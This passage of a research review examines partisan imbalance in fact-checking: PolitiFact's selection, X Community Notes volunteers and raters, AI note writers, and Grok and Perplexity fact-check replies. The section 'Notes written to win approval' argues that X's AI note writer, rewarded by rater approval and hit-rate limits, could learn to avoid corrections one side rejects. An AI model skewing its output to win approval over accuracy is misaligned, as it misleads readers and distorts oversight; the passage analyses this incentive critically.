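Surprisingly, the equation could fit either a strong bias towards Democrats, where the checker wants to confirm their true claims and expose Republicans' false ones, or a mild bias against Democrats. Under the mild bias, if catching a Democrat is worth 1.2 times as much as catching a Republican, the equation balances when 25% of Democratic claims and 30% of Republican claims are false. Democrats lie less because lying is riskier for them. This version also requires a low shame cost and Republicans who lack a true fact more often than Democrats do. The researchers suggest that a checker with mostly left-leaning readers might prefer to catch Democrats because those readers hear more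 Democratic falsehoods.

The model is a useful warning against inferring a motive from a total, but it is weak evidence about PolitiFact's actual motives. It assumes that scrutiny makes politicians more honest, and Bachmann's record of the worst ratings in eight of nine checks suggests that this doesn't always work. It also leaves out critics' main worry, that a checker picks one party's weakest claims and the other's strongest. The main version assumes that at least one of the two politicians is telling the truth, so the two shares rated false can't add up to more than 100%, but PolitiFact's add up to 125%. The model can therefore explain the direction of the gap but not the actual figures. It also counts a checker as neutral only if his sole aim is to catch as many falsehoods as possible, which excludes a journalist who follows the news without favouring either party.

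### Few "true" verdicts

Professional fact-checkers seldom rate the claims they check as true. Lee and colleagues found that 10.95% of PolitiFact's articles and 28.65% of Snopes' gave a verdict of True or Mostly True. These figures are weak evidence of how honest politicians are. Kessler has said that his column skips obviously true statements and prefers claims that are "surprisingly true".

Because fact-checkers confirm few of the claims they check, extra checks are almost always unwelcome to a party. Suppose an organisation publishes 100 checks, 60 of one party and 40 of the other, and rates 11% of each party's claims true or mostly true. The first party's 20 extra checks bring it about 18 more unfavourable or mixed verdicts and only two more confirmations. If the organisation confirmed half of the claims it checked, those 20 checks would bring ten of each.

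A party can therefore receive many more corrections just because its politicians are more famous or it is holding a contested primary, even if both parties are equally accurate and fact-checkers hold them to the same standards.

### The missing list of claims

Measuring selection bias requires a list of the claims that fact-checkers could have checked, and no such list exists for any of these organisations. In *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, Duke University's Reporters' Lab found that local fact-checkers had examined more than 1,300 claims in 2022 up to election day, while thousands more went unchecked. Nobody knows how accurate the unchecked claims were, or whether one party made more of the false ones.

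Without the list, the verdicts can measure a party's honesty only if the fact-checkers selected claims fairly, which is the point in dispute. *Politics, ideology, populism and disinformation. Fact-checking Spanish parties’ political communication* analysed 1,415 false or misleading verdicts by Newtral and another fact-checker, Maldita, and found more disinformation from large, opposition and right-wing parties. That result covers only claims the two organisations chose to check, so it may not reflect how often each party makes false claims overall.

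Greene and colleagues propose two remedies. Fact-checkers could examine claims by a random sample of representatives, chosen to cover different states and levels of seniority. They could also publish the statements they considered and explain why they judged each one checkable or not. Farnsworth and Lichter likewise argue that a record of rejected claims would show how much an organisation's procedures affect its results.

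The second remedy may not require much new work. Newtral's journalists already upload the claims they pick out to a shared platform before the editor chooses among them. If Newtral published that list, outsiders who didn't know the speakers' parties could judge the rejected claims and see whether the editor had passed over more false ones from one side. They still couldn't see which claims the journalists had left off the list, or which events nobody had attended. To help with that, independent listeners could list the checkable claims in recordings of a random sample of speeches and compare their list with the newsroom's.

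## Whether volunteer notes fall more on one party

Volunteers' choices are easier to examine than a newsroom's because X publishes every note they propose. Renault and colleagues used these records to see whether Republicans still receive more corrections than Democrats when fact-checkers aren't involved. They found that Republicans do, by a ratio of 2.3 to 1, and concluded that Republicans share more misleading posts and that political bias among raters can't explain the difference. The first conclusion is probably right, but their data don't fully support the second.

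### The 2.3-to-1 ratio

The study covers the 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called an English-language post misleading, on a total of 162,228 posts. The period ended before X introduced its request button and its AI note writers, so the volunteers found the posts themselves.

X doesn't record its users' party, so the researchers inferred it. One method scores an account by the political figures it follows, with scores above zero counting as Republican and those below zero as Democratic. Another uses an account's connections to place it on a scale from −2.5 (strongly liberal) to 2.5 (strongly conservative). On that scale, the researchers counted only scores above 1 as Republican, so they classified mildly conservative accounts as Democratic. When the two methods disagreed or one produced no result, they used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the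 account's politics from its 500 most recent posts. They kept an account in the study if at least two of the three methods agreed.

The size of the gap depends on these choices. With the first method alone, Republicans received 1.7 times as many helpful notes as Democrats, and with the second alone, 2.1 times as many. Classifying the posts instead of their authors also gives a smaller figure. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label posts by content in a separate Community Notes sample. The model labeled 1,360 as right-leaning and 904 as left-leaning, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The Republican or right-leaning count is larger in every case, but 2.3 is the highest ratio.

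The gap arises because Republican accounts that attract notes attract more of them each, not because there are more such accounts. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reused the data and counted 18,251 Republican accounts with proposed notes and 20,889 Democratic ones. That works out at about 7.2 proposed notes per Republican account and 4.2 per Democratic one.

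### Two steps of about 1.5

The gap opens in two steps, first when volunteers propose notes and again when raters judge them, by almost the same factor each time.

| | Republican posts | Democratic posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that reached helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Notes with helpful status | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

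Bridging guards the second step but not the first, where volunteers are free to ignore one party's posts.

Renault and colleagues consider whether Democrats are overrepresented among the volunteers. If they were, they would propose too many notes on Republican posts, but bridging should then reject the surplus, so the gap between the parties should be smaller among accepted notes than among proposed ones. It is larger, and the researchers infer that the volunteers' politics can't explain it.

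The gap between the parties doesn't seem to come from a few famous accounts or from the subjects people post about. After adjusting for topic and for the author's verified status, followers and number of posts, the researchers found that a note on a Republican's post had 63% higher odds of reaching helpful status, compared with about 60% implied by the unadjusted figures. Only 13 of the 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts reached helpful status, but leaving his account out would raise the Democratic rate only from 6.78% to about 6.84%.

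One side can receive more published notes without posting more false claims, because bridging can reject bad notes but can't supply missing ones. Suppose supporters and opponents of a bypass road each post 100 false claims. Volunteers write accurate notes on 90 of the supporters' claims and 40 of the opponents', and half of the notes on each side reach helpful status. Readers then see 45 corrections of supporters and 20 of opponents, a ratio of 2.25, even if every rater was fair.

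### Why volunteers write notes

Volunteers prefer to correct the other side. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand showed this for the pilot programme in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) summarises their findings, saying that contributors were more likely to judge opponents' posts negatively and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. But according to MIT Sloan, when professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the posts that contributors had called misleading, at least one professional agreed in 86% of cases.

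Martel, Allen and colleagues, now joined by Gordon Pennycook, then asked in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* whether political motives make volunteers less accurate. They first surveyed 2,380 Americans in late 2022. Participants scrolled through 80 headlines and could flag any they thought false, but had to explain each flag in writing. Sixty of the headlines were news, balanced between true and false and between the parties, and the rest were about entertainment.

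Nearly a third of participants flagged nothing, even though the survey was paid. The more politically motivated half, judged by their dislike of the other party, the strength of their views and their political knowledge, wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines. The less motivated half wrote 5,305, with 61.5% on false headlines. The more motivated half was therefore more active and more accurate, but it also targeted the other side more.

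The researchers found much the same on the platform itself, in data from the first months of the pilot in 2021. Two hired fact-checkers judged 461 of the posts that contributors had called misleading. They agreed with 79.1% of the flags from the less politically extreme half of contributors and 78.9% of the flags from the more extreme half, who had written twice as many. A later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, adds that politically motivated users also give high-quality ratings.

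This is good evidence that partisan volunteers can be accurate, but it is weak evidence about whether their notes are balanced. About 83% of the flags in the pilot data were on posts that favoured the other party. A volunteer can be accurate but one-sided if she corrects only real falsehoods and finds nearly all of them in her opponents' posts. The overall selection would even out only if each party had enough volunteers like her.

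A modest imbalance in volunteers' party affiliation would be enough to produce the 60/40 split in the real data, even if the parties posted equal numbers of falsehoods. Suppose 100 volunteers each write six notes, five on the other party's posts and one on their own party's, which is about the proportion in the pilot. If 65 of them are Democrats and 35 are Republicans, they will write 360 notes on Republican posts and 240 on Democratic ones.

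Nobody has shown that the volunteers of 2023 and 2024 were 65% Democrats. The pilot's members were almost evenly balanced, averaging −0.03 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but Twitter had picked them with balance in mind, and the programme has grown much larger since. Equal numbers from each party might not ensure balance anyway, because so few members are active. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters give about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters are also more polarised than the rest, with more lopsided political leanings, and they repeatedly rate notes on the same authors.

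### Why notes on Democrats fail more often

If the mix of volunteers can skew the first step, the case for a real difference between the parties depends more on the second step. Notes on Republican posts may succeed more often because those posts are more often plainly false, or because the notes on Democratic posts are worse.

This second possibility weakens the researchers' argument more than it might seem to. Suppose 30,000 of the roughly 87,000 notes on Democratic posts were frivolous, written to needle a politician, and none reached helpful status. Without them, the success rate for Democrats would be 10.3%, practically the same as for Republicans, so the second step's gap would disappear. The number of displayed notes wouldn't change, but the first step's ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2.3, and the entire asymmetry would come from that step, where bridging offers no safeguard.

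The 30,000 is invented, but there is some reason to think the quality of notes differs by party. In the pilot data, Martel and colleagues found that Republican contributors agreed with the fact-checkers less often than Democratic contributors did, and that a higher share of their notes were on the other party's posts. In the survey, Republican-leaning participants flagged more true headlines and more entertainment headlines than Democratic-leaning participants did, but targeted the other party slightly less. A sceptic could object that the fact-checkers may have leaned left, but this objection is weaker for the survey, where some of the mistaken flags were on entertainment items with no political content.

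Raters could also contribute to the gap if those on one side were more likely to block corrections of their own party. If Republican-leaning raters accepted three accurate corrections of their own side for every two that Democratic-leaning raters accepted of theirs, that alone would produce the second step's factor of 1.5. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* found in simulations that ordinary political bias in ratings strongly affects the algorithm's results, even without coordination. It is not known whether Democratic-leaning raters are more biased in this way. The headline experiment by Appel and colleagues found some favouritism among Democrats and none among Republicans, but its participants judged whether posts should be removed, not whether corrections should be accepted.

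So the claim that rater bias cannot explain the pattern is too strong. The researchers' claim that bias among fact-checkers and academics can't explain it is better supported, since neither group decided which posts got notes.

The breakdown by topic is their best evidence that the gap reflects more than partisan rating. Among posts with helpful notes, Republicans wrote 73.3% of those on politics, 81.9% of those on health, 63.7% of those on the economy, and 66.9% of those outside politics, health, science and the economy. That last figure is still about two to one. Ratings of non-political posts show much less ideological bias, according to research cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. If partisan rating were the main cause, the gap should nearly disappear on those posts, but it narrows much less than that. The argument is weaker against biased selection, because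 volunteers who watch particular accounts could also be picking out the same people's non-political posts.

German-language notes show that the second step, rating, can also reduce an imbalance between parties. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* analysed almost 9,000 such notes from January 2024 to January 2025, each with at least 20 ratings. The Greens drew the most notes of any party, but few of those notes reached helpful status, and the published notes showed no clear party trend. Raters seem to have removed most of the imbalance, as Renault and colleagues would expect bridging to do. However, a few busy politicians account for much of each party's total, so the German figures are a weak basis for comparison.

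### How much each party posts

A party whose supporters write more posts will collect more notes even if their posts are no worse. To check for this, Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts containing the word "the", dated from January 2014 to November 2024. They found more posts by Democrats than by Republicans. The Republican share had risen considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform but was still smaller.

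This refutes the simplest version of the objection. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the researchers classified the random posts by the first method only. By that method, the ratio for helpful notes is 1.7 to 1, not 2.3 to 1.

A larger worry is that most posts containing "the" are about subjects such as football or dinner, which are of no interest to a volunteer. The relevant comparison is between the numbers of widely seen, checkable claims that each party's supporters post, and nobody has counted those. Republicans are prominent in some political conversations on X. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of hostility around elections, examined 1.85 million replies to posts by the two parties. It attributed to Republicans 66% of the replies to Democratic posts and 58% of the replies to Republican posts. Overall, Republicans wrote about 2.5 replies for every one by a Democrat.

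These replies show that Democrats can write more of the posts in a sample of all topics while Republicans write far more in political arguments. But replies are a poor guide to original posts, and these may come from an unusually angry part of the site. If Republicans also wrote far more political posts in general, the number of posts could explain the whole first step. It could less easily explain the second, because writing twice as many posts doesn't make the notes on them more likely to succeed.

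### What users ask for and what gets a note

The request button also helps to examine the first step, because it produces a list of posts that somebody wanted checked. *Request a Note*, by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues, covers the 5.9 million requests that 1.7 million people made between the button's launch in July 2024 and May 2025. The researchers focused on 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each, the number needed to alert the programme's top writers. Of these posts, 53.6% received a proposed note.

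The requests were close to balanced. On a scale from −1 (Democrat) to 1 (Republican), the average author of a requested post scored −0.035. The average was 0.023 for posts that got a note and −0.095 for posts that didn't, so the volunteers' notes went to posts by slightly more Republican authors, on average, than the requests did. After adjusting for features of the post and its author, the researchers found that a post from the Republican end of the scale had 11% to 12% higher odds of getting a note than one from the Democratic end.

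That difference is small compared with a 60/40 split. It is the difference left after the researchers controlled for how misleading GPT-4.1 rated each post and for the author's "misinformation exposure", a score based on PolitiFact's ratings of the public figures the author followed. Posts the model rated wholly misleading had 29% higher odds of getting a note than posts it rated sound. The odds were 88% higher for posts whose authors had the highest possible exposure score than for posts whose authors had the lowest.

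In the second step, notes earned higher helpfulness scores when the post seemed more misleading and when its author had a higher exposure score. After the same adjustments for these two factors, the author's party had no clear relationship with a note's score. This suggests that raters were responding more to the kind of post and account than to party itself.

A conservative critic would object that the exposure score relies on PolitiFact's ratings of who tells the truth, although Community Notes was supposed to work without professional fact-checkers. If PolitiFact is harder on Republicans, adjusting for its ratings would hide some of the volunteers' bias. The researchers also had party scores for fewer than half of the post authors, and posts with five requests are not typical of X.

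Requests seldom determine which posts volunteers write notes on, so the two lists are largely separate judgements about what needs checking. Notes typically arrived after 8.2 hours, while the median requested post took 13.4 hours to collect its fifth request. The researchers estimate that requests prompted notes on only about 12% of the posts. But the people making requests may be partisans too. If Republicans request notes as actively as they reply, they may have asked for checks on many sound Democratic posts. Volunteers who declined those requests would then look biased against Republicans, even though they were only being careful.

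Chuai and colleagues leave open whether volunteers choose their targets by party or one party posts more that needs correcting. Their results favour the second explanation, since how misleading a post appears and the author's sources predict who gets a note and how well it scores, while party adds little. It is still unknown how much of the 2.3 figure would remain if volunteers searched both parties' posts equally hard. Finding out would require assigning them posts at random.

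## What AI annotators do on X, and who approves of it

Volunteers mostly look for mistakes in posts from the other political side. An AI note writer belongs to no party and could check both parties' posts equally closely, but its choices depend on X's rewards, which go to AI writers for notes that human raters approve. Grok's public replies don't need anyone's approval, and they cover many posts that never get a note.

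### Who writes the AI notes

Indicator, a news site that follows fact-checking, found that AI models wrote about 11% of the notes that reached helpful status in December 2025, and that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of such notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Briefing*, which DiResta (2026) wrote with two Indicator journalists, has the newest figure, reporting that six AI accounts, all run by X, wrote 55% of all notes with helpful status in September. Those six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes, so AI writers run by others probably add only a few percentage points to the AI share.

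This growth surprised observers. The R Street Institute, whose data ended in March, thought AI might write 10% to 20% of all notes by the middle of the year. In June, X's own AI writer proposed 41% of all notes, according to Miller and colleagues. In May, Indicator had described a small group of hobbyists and researchers as running the busiest accounts. Observers could tell that most of the displayed AI notes came from X only after the company's engineers published a paper and their code.

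Volunteers with opposite leanings can offset one another, but a slant in X's AI writer could affect more than half of the notes that readers see. X set up Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what counts as misinformation, and DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has taken back much of that power. X has gained more influence over which notes are proposed than over which are shown, because raters can still reject any note its AI writer proposes but can't rate one it never proposes.

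### Notes written to win approval

X sorts posts into four feeds for AI writers. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each of which several users have asked about. The largest has about 24,000 a day, and a single sign of doubt can put a post there. In June, X's AI writer produced about 240,000 drafts from these feeds. It submitted about 40,000 of them, and about 3,600 reached helpful status.

Models trained on past ratings guide most of this selection. One predicts whether a post will get a helpful note from anyone, and another predicts whether raters will accept a particular draft. After submission, a third checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. X gives established AI writers separate running totals of ratings from the left, middle and right of the viewpoint line.

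Miller and colleagues defend this as a way to save volunteers' time. X's AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status in June, but its notes took up only 22% of the ratings. This does save time, but a writer designed to win approval will also learn to avoid corrections that one side refuses to approve.

X's limits on output strengthen this incentive. They depend on a writer's hit rate:

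hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) ÷ all notes that count

Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500.

Suppose supporters of the bypass road write two-thirds of the town's false posts, but they also vote down corrections of their own side. Accurate notes on supporters' posts therefore reach helpful status 5% of the time, compared with 20% for notes on opponents' posts. Every note gets enough ratings to count, and raters mark none as not helpful. An AI writer that covers false posts in proportion has this hit rate:

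2/3 × 5% + 1/3 × 20% = 10%

It may submit 50 notes a day, and readers will see about five of them. Another writer, which also has no view about the road, ignores the supporters. It has a hit rate of 20%, may submit 500 notes a day, and shows readers 100 corrections of opponents.

There is no direct evidence that X's writer favours a party in this way. The model that chooses posts doesn't use the author's party, but it does use the post's text and the author's history of receiving notes. If the volunteers' earlier notes fell too heavily on one party, a model trained on that record could continue the pattern. Choosing more posts from accounts that have received notes could also be right, since accounts that have posted falsehoods may well post more.

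### A field test with the same posts

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how raters judge AI notes. Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, a Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from the left, centre and right. An OpenAI model then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It skipped 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9% because the evidence was too thin.

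The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers had written 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. These notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, who could tell which notes were written by AI because X labels them.

Some notes are better than others and some raters are more generous, so Li and Bakker used a statistical model that gives every note and every rater an individual adjustment. Ratings run from 0 to 1, as in X's own formula. In the fourth version of the model, they divided raters into three groups by their viewpoint factor: left-leaning (below −0.15), neutral, and right-leaning (above 0.15). Leaving out the individual adjustments, the formula is:

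predicted rating = 0.785 + group term + (0.098 + extra term for the group, if an AI wrote the note)

Both group-specific terms are zero for neutral raters. For left-leaning raters, the group term is −0.031 and the extra term is −0.003. For right-leaning raters, they are −0.059 and −0.086. The AI advantage in each group is therefore:

Neutral: 0.098

Left-leaning: 0.098 − 0.003 = 0.095

Right-leaning: 0.098 − 0.086 = 0.012

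The table compares these predictions with the raw data, where the percentages are averages across notes.

| Raters | Predicted rating, human notes | Predicted rating, AI notes | "Helpful" ratings, human notes | "Helpful" ratings, AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 68.1% | 79.6% |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 76.8% | 89.6% |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 67.5% | 73.1% |

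AI notes had an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters the advantage was about 0.01, which is small enough that it could be zero. It was larger in the raw percentages, at almost six points, but those count each note equally, however many ratings it has, and don't adjust for who rated it. By both measures, the advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters than among left-leaning ones.

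Li and Bakker's main version of the model uses each rater's exact position, f, instead of three groups. The AI advantage is then:

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

This gives an advantage of 0.10 at −0.5, on the left, and 0.01 at +0.5, on the right. The advantage disappears at about +0.55, and raters further to the right are predicted to prefer the human notes. On the left, it doesn't disappear until −1.00. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. That is true of the three groups' averages, but the curve suggests it may not be true of the most right-leaning raters, though the curve may fit poorly at the extremes.

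The AI advantage is also modest when the same person judges both kinds of note. Raters who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% of comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

### What the ratings leave open about slant

AI notes were more popular than human notes with every group, but left-leaning and right-leaning raters differed more in how often they approved of them. The gap between the two groups' approval rates was 6.4 points for AI notes and 0.6 points for human notes.

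A leftward slant in the AI notes would produce this pattern. Choosing posts that annoyed right-leaning raters would too, but that can't be the main reason, because the difference was still 5.0 points for AI notes on the 814 posts that also had human notes. Some right-leaning raters may have disliked the AI label itself.

Raters may also have distrusted the AI writer's sources. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes. Volunteers were more likely to cite posts on X, which appeared in 18.7% of their notes and 4.2% of the AI writer's. A rater who thinks Reuters is biased could reject an accurate, neutrally worded note for citing it.

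AI annotators rely on news organisations partly because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, as DiResta found with her election bot. If an official explains an incident on such a site, the bot cannot use the explanation until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. Professional fact-checkers' choices about what to check may therefore influence AI notes too. An AI writer can more easily correct a false claim that PolitiFact has examined than one that PolitiFact passed over.

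Raters seldom complained that the AI notes were slanted. Those who gave a note less than full marks could choose reasons from a list. On posts with both kinds of note, they called the AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time and the human notes 22.3% of the time. They called the notes incorrect at about the same rate (24.0% for AI and 22.6% for human), so the AI notes' advantage seems to be in tone and sourcing more than in accuracy.

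Raters judge one note at a time, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the writer treats the parties equally. To test that, researchers would need to compare the posts the writer chose with the posts it skipped, separately for each party.

### Why two studies rank AI and human notes differently

From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes on X. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. On political subjects, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones. But in Li and Bakker's field test, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones.

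| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: notes on the AI writer's posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| The same, with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| The same, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Much of the reversal comes from the human notes, whose display rate is twice as high in the second row as in the first. R Street compared AI notes with all the notes volunteers wrote, including those on posts that few people had seen. Li and Bakker included only human notes on posts that their AI writer had also annotated. X had offered those posts to AI writers because enough users had flagged them, so the posts were more likely to attract raters.

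The AI notes in the field test also arrived late. Volunteers can write about a post as soon as they see it, but the AI writer had to wait for users to flag it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings, and the median human note got 51. X's formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, so a late note can miss the threshold even if everyone who rates it approves.

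The comparisons in the last two rows of the table reduce this disadvantage, and they show almost no difference between AI and human notes. The comparison of notes written within an hour of each other covers only 405 notes, so it could miss a moderate difference. Still, the two-to-one advantage R Street reported is probably due at least as much to which posts AI writers chose as to the quality of their notes.

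The advantage may also have shrunk as AI output grew. By October, according to DiResta and her co-authors, about 9% of notes from X's own accounts were reaching helpful status, about the same as for other leading AI writers and lower than for some of the busiest volunteers. Their figure includes notes the accounts had deleted, so it isn't strictly comparable with R Street's.

### The notes missing from the success rate

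R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", which is meant to separate a note's quality from the shortage of raters. It counts only notes that raters had either accepted or rejected:

AI notes: 5,673 helpful out of 6,391 = 88.8%

Human notes: 35,118 helpful out of 51,248 = 68.5%

This measure omits notes that X's filter for one-sided support has blocked. Their official status remains "Needs More Ratings", because raters from the other side might still support them. R Street therefore treats them as having no verdict, even if dozens of people have rated them.

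That omission matters a great deal for a study of balance. About 22,500 of the AI notes were still waiting for a verdict, and R Street classified only 7,040 of them as short of ratings. By its own account, the filter had blocked the rest, which comes to roughly 15,500 notes. If those notes counted as failures, the AI success rate would be:

5,673 ÷ (6,391 + 15,500) = 26%

Many of the blocked notes may have been accurate, so 26% isn't a better measure of quality. But the 88.8% figure doesn't show that AI notes usually get support from both sides, because it excludes most of the notes that didn't. R Street gives no matching figure for blocked human notes, so it isn't clear how including blocked notes would change the comparison. The simple display rate avoids this problem because it counts every note.

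### When no note was needed

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. R Street found this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. On posts with both kinds of note, Li and Bakker found it in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes.

These notes were often accurate but beside the point. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer confirmed that a public figure had attended a security conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there. Other AI notes corrected jokes. Li and Bakker likewise say that their AI writer took satire and personal opinions too literally.

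An unnecessary note can still affect balance. In the bypass town, suppose supporters often exaggerate for comic effect and opponents usually write plainly. An AI writer that can't recognise a joke would correct supporters more often, even if each correction was true. Raters on both sides might stop most of these notes, but reviewing them would take time. R Street estimates that volunteers had already spent about 6,900 hours judging AI notes they considered unnecessary.

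### Notes that confirm a post

X shows readers only notes that call a post misleading, however helpful raters find notes that confirm a post. In X's scoring code, the two rules that grant helpful status exclude confirming notes, while the rules that reject notes apply to both kinds.

According to Wack and Warren, X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, after raters often said that the posts didn't need a note. Later that year it began giving them statuses again, except for helpful status, which X says in its documentation it plans to allow.

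AI writers can't propose notes confirming that a post is accurate. R Street reports that X's interface lets them annotate only posts they classify as misleading, whereas volunteers classified the post as not misleading in 17.6% of their notes. When an AI writer examines an accurate post, it can only find fault with it or leave it alone. This restriction may contribute to the complaints about unnecessary notes.

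The rule also limits what researchers can learn about support from Community Notes. Displayed notes almost never support the posts they appear under, so the support gap is close to zero whatever the annotators' politics. Any imbalance must appear in which posts the notes dispute.

Volunteers still write notes that confirm posts. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026, and found 2,981 confirming notes on 1,557 of them. Raters marked these notes "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes disputing posts. X displayed none of the confirming notes. The percentages combine all raters, so they don't show that people on opposite sides agreed, but they weaken the argument that nobody wants such notes.

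Which side loses more from the rule depends on how the loss is counted. Suppose people question 600 posts by the road's supporters, of which 45% are accurate, and 400 by its opponents, of which 60% are accurate. The rule would prevent confirmations from being displayed on 270 of the supporters' posts and 240 of the opponents', so supporters would lose more confirmations in total, but opponents would lose them on a larger share of their questioned posts.

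### What Grok said about the same posts

Grok often confirms posts. In Wack and Warren's sample, it gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Only 3.3% of all the posts Grok was asked about carried a displayed note, and 84.4% had no note of any kind.

The 51.4% figure leaves out less definite answers. Of all the posts Grok answered, it judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge the rest. Wack and Warren used a Claude model to sort the answers into these categories. When two people each sorted the same 100 answers, their labels matched Claude's on only 74%, mostly because Claude labeled more answers as mixed. The labels almost always matched when both the people and Claude had labeled an answer as a clear verdict.

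Some people who ask "is this true?" are mocking the post's author, not seeking an answer. When Wack and Warren used Claude to identify and exclude these questions, the share of posts Grok judged true rose slightly, to 53.2%. The share also varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. So the main finding doesn't seem to depend on insincere questions or on a single subject, but it does depend on Grok's judgments being correct. A share near 50% also doesn't show that Grok is neutral, because a model that wrongly confirmed one side's false posts and wrongly rejected the other side's true ones could produce the same total.

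Community Notes mostly agreed with Grok. X displayed notes on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and on 1.6% of those it judged true. Of the notes on posts judged true, 37.4% did not contradict Grok, because they addressed the framing, missing context or a minor detail without disputing the post's main claim.

Grok is much faster than the notes system. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. By then, anyone following the thread might have read Grok's answer.

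People use Grok for more than checking facts. Bobek and colleagues classified 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 17.8% were requests to verify something, while 36.6% were requests for other information. Politics was the most common subject, and 76.8% of the users in the sample used Grok only once. Asking Grok about a post did not predict whether volunteers would later correct it.

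Grok may still be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how active Community Notes would have been if X had never introduced Grok's replies. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate in the three months after the launch. Other changes at the time could have contributed to the decline. If Grok did cause it, some readers have switched from notes that raters with opposing views had to approve to answers that needed no approval.

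### Who asks Grok and Perplexity, and about whom

Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who found the 2.3-to-1 ratio in Community Notes, also collected English-language requests for fact-checks made to AI models on X from February to September 2025 (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026). Some went to Grok and others to a bot run by Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Wack and Warren report that the latest version of the paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests.

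People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. But users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. They may have doubted those posts more, or the political conversations they follow may include more posts by Republicans.

Both models were also more likely to judge Republicans' posts inaccurate. The larger number of requests can't explain this, because the researchers compared rates, not totals. Democrats choosing the worst Republican posts probably isn't the only cause either, since Grok showed the same pattern and most of its partisan users were Republicans. But users of both parties may have picked Republicans' most doubtful posts, and the two models may lean the same way politically. The result is consistent with a real difference in accuracy, like the one found in the studies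 of professional fact-checkers and volunteers, but it can't establish how large that difference is.

Even if the models share a lean, they often rate the same post differently. An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* reports that they agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one model called the post true and the other called it false. The disagreements on the remaining third were milder.

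Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they checked with a Perplexity model, but they asked it about each post's central claim and left out the cases it couldn't resolve. Neither condition applied to the public bots, which could focus on different parts of the same post.

Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers. In the earlier version of the paper, they compared verdicts on 100 posts:

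| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's public replies and a fact-checker | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's public replies and a fact-checker | 57.7% |
| Two fact-checkers | 64.0% |

Both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, not through X, agreed with them more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' own. In the latest version of the paper, which uses 188 posts and three fact-checkers, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

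Grok 3 was therefore almost as close to the professionals as they were to each other. This is a limited endorsement, because the professionals disagreed on two posts in five. The overall rate also does not show the direction of the errors. A disagreement rate of 42.1% on 188 posts means about 79 disagreements. The agreement rate would be the same whether Grok was harsher than the fact-checker on 40 Republican posts and more lenient on 39 Democratic ones, or its errors were spread evenly.

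### When people know that Grok wrote the answer

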